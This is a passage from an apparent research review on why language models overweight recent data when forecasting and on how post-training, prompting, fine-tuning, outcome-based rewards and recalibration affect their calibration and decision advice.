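A model might also give the latest figure too much weight because of where it appears in the prompt. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that position matters even before training. In most language models, each piece of text can draw only on the pieces before it. Early pieces can therefore influence the end of the text by very many routes through the model's layers, and the last piece has a direct route, but pieces in the middle have neither advantage.

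Chowdhury calculated how strongly a small change at each position in a text would affect the final internal state of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random parameters. The influence was high at the start of the text, low in the middle and high at the very end. A fully trained version of the model had the same overall pattern.

Human text can't explain an imbalance in a model that hasn't been trained on any. But the imbalance is in how much each piece of text influences the model's internal state, which is different from a forecast. The extra influence at the end also belongs to the last piece of text, which in a typical prompt is part of the question and comes after the latest return.

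Trained models also rely on recent words more generally. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found that this reliance grew from layer to layer and remained when they scrambled the words, so it doesn't depend on what the text means. Training may still have taught it, because nearby words are usually the best guide to the next one. In that case the model would have learned the habit from human text without copying a human forecasting error.

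The habit also varies between models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the text between repeated words to isolate the effect of position in seven models. The models differed in how much they emphasized early and late items. This could help explain why some models extrapolate much more than others, though Bajaj and colleagues didn't test forecasts.

### A default that is sometimes reasonable

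A forecaster who knows nothing about a series can sensibly start by expecting persistence, because prices, populations and GDP all tend to be close to their previous values. A few observations of a new series should change that expectation only partly.

Suppose a forecaster expects a persistence of about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then sees 12 values of a series whose persistence is actually 0. An estimate from 12 values has a standard error of about 0.29. Even if that estimate is exactly right, combining it optimally with the forecaster's expectation gives a persistence of about 0.4. With 40 values, the result is about 0.23. A forecaster who reasoned perfectly would therefore appear to overreact to both series, and more so to the shorter one.

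This explains only part of what the models did. A forecaster who put the persistence at 0.23 would make forecasts that varied about a quarter as much as the series. Qwen3-32B had 40 values, and its forecasts varied almost as much as the series. GPT-4o put nearly the same weight on the latest return whether the simulated persistence was 0.9 or −0.9. For the series with a persistence of −0.9, the same calculation with 12 values gives an estimate of about −0.5, so a reasonable forecaster would have expected a bad month to follow a good one.

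A model might learn such a default from the many slow-moving series in its training text. It would then be applying a pattern that is true of those series to others where it doesn't hold, rather than inheriting a human error. Correcting what commentators wrote about trends would not change the default.

### Clues in the models' behaviour

In the share-ranking experiments, GPT-4o put almost the same weight on the latest figures when Chen and colleagues relabelled share returns as changes in cash flow. If the model had learned from market commentary that winning shares keep winning, the new label should have changed those weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that overweighting recent observations is a general feature of how these models process sequences of numbers. That fits an effect of position or a general default better than inheritance from investors. The models could still have inherited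 a broader human bias, because people extrapolate about many things besides shares.

Another difference is that Forcerank users gave more weight to losses in the latest week's returns, while GPT-4o gave more weight to gains. If GPT-4o had copied these users closely, it would have given more weight to losses too. But other people wrote its training text, and they may have paid more attention to gains.

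However, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the average human rankings at 0.28, and some of that correlation remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the past twelve weeks of returns. Since GPT-4o saw only those returns, it must have responded to some pattern in them that people also respond to and that the researchers' linear model misses. Inheriting the bias from human text would produce this kind of overlap, but GPT-4o could also have picked up the same pattern independently.

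Bini and colleagues found that larger models were less biased than smaller ones on artificial series. This suggests that biased training text isn't the whole explanation. If it were, larger models should reproduce the bias more faithfully, because they predict text better.

The same researchers found the opposite trend in questions about preferences, such as whether to take $500 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, the newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues conjecture, without having tested either idea, that human ratings have made the preferences of advanced models more human, while more data and computing power have helped these models work out the correct statistics.

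Their results do not fit well with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that raters reinforce extrapolation. If advanced models depend more on human ratings, and those ratings pass on beliefs as well as preferences, the models' beliefs should also have become more humanlike.

Together, these clues count against the idea that a model simply copies what investors think. They fit better with a mixed explanation, in which training text contains biased commentary, accurate data and lessons in statistics, and more capable models may be better at using the right one. The comparison by size is the weakest part of this reasoning, because the sizes of most of these models are uncertain.

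### What post-training does to calibration

The clearest evidence that post-training can introduce an error comes from calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) reported that training on human ratings could make a model less calibrated by concentrating its probability on too few answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama 2. The pretrained version was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers changed more when the researchers reworded the question.

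*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretrained models are well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the 70% would help it predict its training text, and the change is easy enough that training should already have made it. The argument applies when a model can predict, before answering, what kind of answer it is likely to give. It doesn't apply to training on ratings, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

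To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated at almost every size, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B became much too confident when its post-training included comparisons between better and worse answers as well as example answers. The pretrained version and a version post-trained only on example answers were both fairly well calibrated.

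Reasoning step by step also harmed calibration on mathematics problems, sometimes by making models underconfident. The explanation for good calibration no longer applies in this case, because a model that still has to work out its answer can't predict it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six newer models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The gap in the table is the average difference between the probability a model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were right.

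| Model | Correct, pretrained | Correct, post-trained | Gap, pretrained | Gap, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but less calibrated. The calibration gap grew by 0.16 on average, with 0.13 coming from the training itself and 0.03 from the chat format. The models were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure of confidence, when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user.

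Part of the reason may be the benchmarks developers use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score at least as well as one that abstains, and developers who aim for high scores will favour models that guess.

These results offer an alternative explanation for GPT-4o's overly narrow ranges for share returns. The executives' ranges were also too narrow, but post-training could have narrowed the model's even if overconfident human writing had no influence. The evidence applies less clearly to world events, because Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, the opposite of the overconfidence in these multiple-choice tests.

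### Training on outcomes

Post-training can also improve calibration if the reward depends on what happened, such as a Brier score on questions whose answers are known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models after such training and was better calibrated.

The details of the training method matter, though. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that two scoring rules that both favour honest probabilities can still teach a model different things from limited examples. *AlphaBet* (2026) identifies a more serious problem in a common method that has a model make several forecasts for the same question and divides their rewards by how much the rewards vary.

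Dividing rewards by their variation can push a model's forecasts away from the true probability. Suppose a model forecasts many similar events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and for each event it tries both 69% and 71%. When the event happens, 71% has the better Brier score by 0.012. When it doesn't, 69% is better by 0.028. The event happens 70% of the time, so the two advantages balance exactly (0.7 × 0.012 = 0.3 × 0.028), and training doesn't push the model away from 70%. Dividing by the variation makes every win count the same. The higher forecast wins seven times out of ten, so training then pushes the model above 70%. AlphaBet reports that in its experiments, dividing rewards this way made the probabilities worse but hardly changed the share of correct answers.

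### Experiments that could settle the cause

The explanations imply different results, so experiments could distinguish between them. The table shows the results we would expect from each if it were the only cause.

| Experiment | Biased forecasts in the text | Position in the input | Human ratings | Default learned from accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the pretrained version | Bias present | Bias present | Little or no bias | Bias present |
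| List the newest value first | Follows the newest value | Follows the last value listed | Follows the newest value | Follows the newest value |
| Correct the forecasts in the training text | Bias weaker | No change | No change | No change |
| Add many series with low persistence to the training text | No change | No change | No change | Bias weaker |

Reversing the order of the data takes the least work of these tests. A researcher would label each value with its date, give the model the same series in both orders, and compare how much weight its forecasts put on the newest value. This works on any model, including those whose developers publish nothing about their training.

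Comparing pretrained and post-trained versions requires models for which both are public, such as the six that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used. They ran the pretrained version, the post-trained version without the chat format, and the post-trained version with it, to separate the effect of post-training from that of the format. A researcher could adapt this design to forecasting by replacing the multiple-choice questions with AR(1) series and measuring perceived persistence in each condition. Testing the many copies of OLMo 2 saved during training would also show when the bias appears.

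Another approach is to use models trained only on text up to a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced twelve such models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applied the same limit to the instruction data, and one of its models was trained only on text from 1999 or earlier. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) introduced models with up to 4 billion parameters.

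These models can forecast real events from later years without look-ahead bias, so a researcher could test whether they extrapolate from news as well as from artificial series. A researcher could also test whether a model whose training text ends during a boom extrapolates more than one whose text ends after a crash. But text from any period contains both commentary and data, and each later model is trained on most of the same text as the earlier ones. A difference between the models would suggest that the text matters, but wouldn't show which part of it does.

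The decisive experiment would change only the forecasts in the training text. A researcher could train one model on ordinary text, a second on the same text with market commentary and other predictions removed, and a third on the same text with the predictions rewritten to include the right amount of mean reversion. A fourth model, trained on the ordinary text minus an equal amount of unrelated material, would show whether any effect comes from training on less text. If human forecasts transmit the bias, perceived persistence should be lower in the second model than in the first and fourth, and probably lowest in the third.

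The work on stereotypes shows that such an experiment is possible and that its results could be messy. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their training text. Removing text from Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one test and lowered it on the other. Across ten models trained on identical text, the overall score on one test varied by 4 percentage points, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Because chance can affect scores this much, a researcher would need to train several models on each version of the text.

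Researchers would also need models large enough to forecast competently, since a model that can't follow a series at all may repeat the last number. Training several large models from scratch on each version of the text would be very expensive. Continuing to pretrain an existing model on the altered text would cost much less, but that model would already have been trained on the original forecasts, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

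## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

A correction can work even if nobody knows what caused the bias. The easiest correction is a better prompt. Developers can also train the model further, and users can correct its forecasts afterwards.

### Instructions in the prompt

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve monthly returns and asked where the stock market would go over the next six months. They tried four additions to this prompt. Three were single sentences telling GPT-4o to think step by step, to apply an appropriate model to the data, or to avoid human biases. For the fourth, they had GPT-4o turn the main findings of Greenwood and Shleifer into a new prompt. This prompt explained that investors often expect recent returns to continue and are usually wrong, and told GPT-4o to consider whether the pattern would reverse or persist.

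| Addition to the prompt | Weight on the latest month | Total weight on all twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 40.2 |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 37.2 |
| Apply an appropriate model | 7.61 | 37.6 |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 32.7 |
| Findings of Greenwood and Shleifer | 6.21 | 30.7 |

*Totals calculated from the results of Chen and colleagues.*

Past returns had no reliable relationship with the returns that followed, so the right weights on them were close to zero. The research findings helped most, reducing the weight on the latest month by about 30%. The instruction to apply a model mainly moved weight from the latest month to the month before.

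The prompt based on Greenwood and Shleifer also nearly gave away the answer by describing such expectations as poor predictors. Chen and colleagues didn't test it on series in which returns persist, where it might make the model too cautious.

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. For share returns, this warning cut the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to 0.234. On artificial series, it helped least when the persistence was 0 and the latest value was useless for forecasting. The overreaction measure b hardly changed in that case (−0.456 to −0.438), but it halved when the persistence was 0.8 (−0.315 to −0.155). Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" slightly increased the weight for share returns, from 0.394 to 0.430.

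Bini and colleagues gave a similar instruction to twelve models before asking them psychologists' questions about beliefs and preferences. The share of rational answers rose by 3.3 percentage points for beliefs, which could easily be chance, and by 4.3 points for preferences. They then tried more detailed instructions on three questions about gambles. Giving the models a four-step procedure for making a rational choice didn't help. Summarizing Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on how people misjudge gambles, and telling the models to avoid those mistakes, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

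A research summary therefore helped in one experiment and hurt in another. One task was choosing between gambles and the other was forecasting, but the contrast is still a good reason to test a prompt on the actual task before relying on it.

Changing the prompt did little to correct GPT-4o's overly narrow forecast ranges. Its 80% ranges for share returns contained the outcome 69.3% of the time with the original prompt and between 69.8% and 71.9% of the time with four alternatives. Telling GPT-4o to apply a model also made its expected returns more optimistic, raising them from 0.61 to 0.87 percentage points a month above the historical average.

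### Fine-tuning with a small add-on

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the answers it should give. Changing all 32 billion parameters of Qwen3-32B would take a lot of computing power and could damage its other abilities, so Gao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead.

A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. LoRA keeps these grids fixed and adds a small correction to some of them. Suppose a grid is 5,000 by 5,000, or 25 million numbers. LoRA creates one strip of 5,000 by 16 numbers and another of 16 by 5,000. Multiplying the strips produces a full-sized grid of corrections, but training adjusts only the 160,000 numbers in the strips, less than 1% of the original. One strip starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

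For the artificial series, Gao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They set aside some series for testing and recorded the original model's forecasts.
2. They generated 128 new series for each of six levels of persistence, which gave them about 30,000 forecasting questions.
3. They paired each question with the best possible forecast. If the persistence was 0.2 and the latest value was 10, the forecast for the next period was 2. They didn't use the actual next value, because it includes a random shock that nobody could predict.
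4. They trained the add-on to give these answers, and stopped when its forecasts for a separate set of series no longer improved.
5. They tested the new model on the series from the first step.

Training cost a few hundred dollars. Afterwards, b was −0.073 when the persistence was 0 and −0.027 for a random walk, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero at all six persistence levels.

These figures make the correction look more complete than it was. The table shows how much the forecasts varied, measured by their standard deviation.

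| True persistence | Next period, best forecasts | Next period, before training | Next period, after training | Two periods ahead, best forecasts | Two periods ahead, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 35 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

*Best forecasts calculated from the process; the rest from Gao and colleagues.*

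The forecasts for the next period improved greatly, but the forecasts for two periods ahead were still poor. When the persistence was 0, they averaged 6, although the right answer was always 0.

Errors in the two-period forecasts also push b towards zero, because erratic earlier forecasts produce large revisions mostly unrelated to the later error. If the two-period forecasts had been perfect and the others unchanged, b would have been −1 when the persistence was 0, suggesting extreme overreaction even though the forecasts would have been better.

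### Whether the model learned to judge persistence

The improved forecasts for the next period varied little when persistence was low and a lot when it was high. The model must therefore have been estimating persistence from the past values, not just applying a fixed rule such as "stay close to the average".

It's unclear how far this skill extends. The test series had the same six levels of persistence as the training series, and all of them were built around an average of 0. The best forecast for such a series is never further from 0 than the latest value. The training examples therefore never teach a model to forecast that a series rising away from 0 will keep rising, so a model trained only on them might underestimate a genuine trend, such as growth in a company's sales. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, or whether training on artificial series improves forecasts of share returns.

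For share returns, the model was trained separately on data from 2001 to 2011 and tested on data from 2016 to 2024. Nobody knows the best possible forecast for a share, so the next month's actual return served as the right answer. Training changed the model's weight on the latest month's return from 0.394 to −0.120, so it now expected shares that had recently done well to do worse.

Recent winners did do slightly worse, but the actual weight was only −0.048, so the model had gone from predicting too much continuation to predicting too much reversal. Its forecasts also became far too optimistic, rising from an average of 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year compounded.

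The new forecasts were at least positively correlated with actual returns, which were about 0.14 percentage points higher for each one-point increase in the forecast. With the original model, they were 0.07 points lower. Forecasting 1% for every share in every month would still have been more accurate than either version, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

Teaching a model to expect reversals could make its forecasts worse where trends continue. For example, unemployment that has risen for three months usually stays high, and such a model would forecast a fall too soon. Until someone tests the share-return version on other data, it is safest to use it only for share returns.

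### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Most world events have no known correct probability, so developers can't build examples like those for the artificial series. They can instead have a model forecast events whose outcomes it hasn't seen and reward it according to what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, using the negative of the Brier score as the reward.

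*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The researchers trained the model on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965. For each training question, the model received summaries of news from before the forecast date and made eight attempts. Training then raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the average for that question. The researchers compared several rewards, including the Brier score and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

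| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.204 | 0 |

*The last row is calculated from the share of test questions that resolved "yes", 28.5%.*

Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over the base rate. Training with the Brier score cut the calibration gap by 48%, and training with the log score cut it by 61%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning that most questions resolve "no", because the trained models gave low probabilities much more often. But the model also became slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, it gave the higher probability to the right one 75% of the time after training with the Brier score, up from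 72%.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the same model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on Metaculus questions from spring 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models tested. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. These gains may be overstated, because some of the training questions dated from after the test period and could have taught the model about events it was tested on.

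Smaller models can benefit too. OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model, was trained on questions written from news articles. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that it did better than much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 on 449 Metaculus questions from 2025, though gpt-oss-120b remained clearly ahead. According to its developers' post, *OpenForecaster*, its forecasts for related questions became 15% less inconsistent overall, measured by how much a bettor could gain from the contradictions. But they became 46% more inconsistent when one question asked whether something would happen and another asked whether it would not. Such pairs can reveal a lean towards "yes", so the model may still have this bias despite its better accuracy.

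Other questions require the model to supply both an answer and its confidence, such as who will win an election. If a reward counts only correct answers, the model loses nothing by always claiming certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore subtracts a Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20. The model can't gain by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because that scores 0.

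None of these studies measured extrapolation. Rewarding accuracy should in principle reduce it, but the incentive is weak. Forecasting 70% when the true chance is 60% worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, while the score on a single question is 0.09 or 0.49 depending on the outcome. Training would need many questions to detect the error amid that noise, and the model would have to identify which questions involve a trend. If most trends happened to continue during the training period, the rewards could train the model to extrapolate more.

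### Handing the numbers to a statistical routine

A language model can choose the data and have ordinary software calculate the forecast. Simple percentiles of past returns gave better 80% ranges than GPT-4o did with any of the prompts, and the standard method that Afrouzi and colleagues used gives an estimate close to the true persistence of a long artificial series.

The large models that Bini and colleagues tested became more biased when the prompt included the formula behind the series, but they still had to produce the forecasts themselves instead of running a routine to compute them.

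A routine can't account for a central bank having just changed course, so a user may want the model to adjust its result, but this can reintroduce the bias. A sensible precaution is to record both figures and check later whether the adjustments improved the forecasts.

Software can help with one-off events too. Mantic's model describes several scenarios and how soon the event might happen in each, and a tool turns these into a probability. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that peace talks are serious, and estimates that the chance of a ceasefire before the deadline is 50% if they are and 5% if they aren't. The tool would return 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. This makes the model consider how much time is left, though Mantic's results don't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the research.

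Breaking a question into smaller ones also helps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that doing so improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The smaller questions also led to more research, which may explain the improvement.

### Averaging runs and capping extreme forecasts

Averaging several runs of one model removes random variation but leaves the bias. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a model's forecasts average 70% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The expected cost in Brier score is

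bias² + variance ÷ number of runs

For one run, the expected squared error is 0.0100 from bias plus 0.0064 from random variation, or 0.0164. Averaging five independent runs lowers it to 0.0113, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.0100. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that taking the median of repeated answers improved forecasts modestly, but less than training on outcomes did. Averaging different models has a similar limit if they make the same errors.

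Capping keeps forecasts within limits such as 3% and 97%. It protects against rare, severe errors, such as when a model misreads a question and is almost certain of the wrong answer. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 97% reduces the score by about 3 points if the event happens and raises it by about 340 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 0.9% of such forecasts are wrong.

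In an autumn 2025 Metaculus survey of bot makers, 47% of those in the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% in the lower half of the prize winners. The sample was small, and the best bots differed in other ways. A cap also would not correct a forecast of 70% that should be 60%, the kind of error a moderate extrapolation bias would usually produce.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

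Recalibration uses a model's record on past questions to adjust its new probabilities. It works well when the model makes the same error across questions. The three models Spiro tested all overestimated how often events happen, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the bias. If events that a model puts at 50% happen only 35% of the time, a simple correction is to multiply the odds in every forecast by 0.54. A forecast of 50% then becomes 35%, and one of 80% becomes 68%.

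This costs far less than training a model and may achieve much of the same improvement in calibration. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing the two methods with the same model, data and computing budget.

Extrapolation is harder to correct because the error depends on the recent trend, and recalibration uses only the forecast probability. In the earlier example, a system gives 70% to every event, when the true chance is 60% for events with a recent trend and 80% for the others. Any rule that uses only the 70% must give both kinds of event the same new probability, so it can't lower the first to 60% and raise the second to 80%.

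The correction would need to depend on whether an event has a trend. In this example, multiplying the odds by 0.64 for events with a trend and by 1.71 for the others would bring both forecasts to the right values. Estimating separate corrections requires many resolved questions of each kind, and someone has to decide what counts as a trend before seeing the outcomes.

Even two groups may be too few, because the right correction also depends on persistence. GPT-4o gave the latest return almost the same weight whatever the persistence of the simulated series. A forecaster that always assumes a persistence of 0.9 would forecast 9 after a value of 10. If the true persistence is 0.2, the forecast should be 2, and multiplying the 9 by 2/9 fixes the error. But if the true persistence is 0.9, the same correction would turn a correct forecast of 9 into a 2. To avoid this, the user would have to estimate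 the persistence of each series, and a statistical routine that can do that can also make the forecast.

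## Relying on model forecasts for decisions and strategic advice

Few people will estimate how persistent a series is before asking a model to forecast it, because the model's forecast is so quick and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

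The best systems now roughly match superforecasters in tournaments, so refusing to use them because models sometimes extrapolate too much would usually be a mistake. People have the same bias, and most users can't consult a superforecaster.

But those tournament results come from specialised systems. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that models without special tuning score just over 61 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 62.8 for ordinary people and 68.9 for superforecasters. Someone who types a question into a chatbot may therefore get a forecast only about as good as an ordinary person's. Even a specialised system's record shows only its average performance on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

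### The cost of a moderate bias

Suppose a firm's monthly sales average 100 units, last month's were 130, and the persistence is 0.2. The right forecast for this month is 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 106. A model that forecasts as if the persistence were 0.6 predicts 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 118. If the firm orders that many, it will overstock by 12 units on average. After a month of 70, the right forecast is 94 and the model's is 82, so a firm that follows the model will run short by 12 on average.

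A manager who checks only the average error won't notice this bias, and the typical error doesn't look alarming either. The table assumes monthly sales have a standard deviation of 20.

| Forecasting rule | Forecast after a month of 130 | Typical error over many months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last month | 130 | 25.3 |
| Model with a perceived persistence of 0.6 | 118 | 21.2 |
| Always the average | 100 | 20.0 |
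| Correct persistence | 106 | 19.6 |

*The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.*

The model's typical error is only 8% larger than the smallest possible error, but the firm would do better to forecast 100 every month than to use the model. Its forecasts do the most harm after unusual months, when a manager is also most likely to ask for one.

Whether a forecast error matters depends on the decision. A firm that can only order in boxes of 50 will buy three boxes whether the forecast is 106 or 118 units. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance to an event whose true chance is 60%. A company that insures against any risk above 30% will buy insurance either way, but one that insures only above 65% will buy it by mistake.

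### Why advice needs more than a forecast

A model can answer "What will sales be next month?" with a single forecast. To give good advice on whether to start an advertising campaign, it has to forecast sales both with and without the campaign, then weigh the difference against the cost.

Extrapolation bias distorts that comparison. Suppose sales have fallen to 70 and the firm runs a campaign that has no effect. Sales will still recover to 94 on average. If the model forecast 82 without a campaign, the campaign will appear to have added 12 units. After a month of 130, the same useless campaign would appear to have reduced sales by 12 units, because the model forecast 118 and sales were 106. A firm that judges its actions against these forecasts will conclude that it should intervene after bad months and leave things alone after good ones.

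Advice also depends on distinguishing conditional questions from causal ones. A conditional question is about how likely one thing is if another turns out to be true, while a causal question is about what would change if someone made it true. Alexander gives the example of whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if their victory does no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could help them win and then last into 2027.

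The chance of an outcome if an event happens can differ greatly from the chance if it doesn't, even when the event has no effect on the outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is weak and will stay weak whoever wins the election, and that the Democrats have a 70% chance of winning in a weak economy and 40% in a strong one. The chance of a weak economy is then 54% if they win and 25% if they lose, although the result doesn't affect the economy. A voter who read those two forecasts as advice would wrongly blame the Democrats for the 29-point difference.

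A forecaster can narrow the gap by accounting for other factors, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast, but a machine could handle them. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works.

### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

Several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts. Yet according to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed to misinterpret the conditional questions. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

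Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible futures happens. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, got around this by using replayable simulations. They ran eight games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities and fight wars. They paused each game at turn 60 and continued it 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of continuations in which an event happened gave its true probability. Each of 24 models read a report on the game and made a forecast. The researchers then gave the model one fact about what happened later and asked for a new forecast.

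When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, with no consistent tendency towards too much or too little. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. No model did better than a simple rule that ignored the fact and based its forecast on how often similar events had happened in the other games.

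This is weaker evidence against conditional reasoning than it seems. The average squared gap between the models' new forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119. A forecaster who ignored the fact but knew the true probability without it would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from forecasting the game badly even before accounting for the fact. Some of the error was unavoidable because the report left out part of the game's state. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

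The models did better at forecasting the effect of an action. Lee and colleagues gave them simulated epidemics among 5,000 people and asked how many would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population was vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. For a question like this, a health department would usually get a better forecast by having the model run the equations than by asking it for a number.

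Lee and colleagues also found that models' upper estimates were often too low, which matters to anyone planning for a bad case. They asked models for a level that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time, mostly because civilizations grew more than the models expected. The researchers then tested 28 models on historical measles outbreaks in US states, where case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the level 82% of the time. A health service that had prepared for that level would have run short about four times in five. This error is the opposite of extrapolating too much and resembles people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth.

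Model forecasts can also fail when a pattern suddenly breaks. *ForecastBench-Sim* found that more capable models generally forecast better. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, argues that they can forecast worse when a war or change of regime interrupts a regular pattern they rely on. Both could be true, since an average over many questions can hide failures on the few that involve a shock. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of eleven models in the same game, the rankings on ordinary forecasts didn't consistently match those on questions about interventions. A user therefore can't assume that the top model on a forecasting leaderboard gives the best advice.

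Evidence from real interventions is mixed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared model forecasts with 3,068 results from 39 papers and found small errors when the models were given the researchers' plans for each study, although small errors are easier to achieve if most of the effects are small. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models on two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. The models, including versions trained on similar trials, didn't reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour. A firm might reasonably use a model to choose which ideas to test, but these results don't support using its forecasts in place of a test.

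### Asking a second model

A user who doubts one model's answer might ask two others, but they may make similar errors. Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

If the models' errors have equal variance, averaging n of them leaves this share of it:

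(1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n

With three models and an error correlation of 0.77, the average forecast has 85% (2.54 ÷ 3) of a single model's error variance. Averaging therefore removes only about 15% of the variance, compared with 67% for three models with independent errors. By this measure, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's own figure is 1.3).

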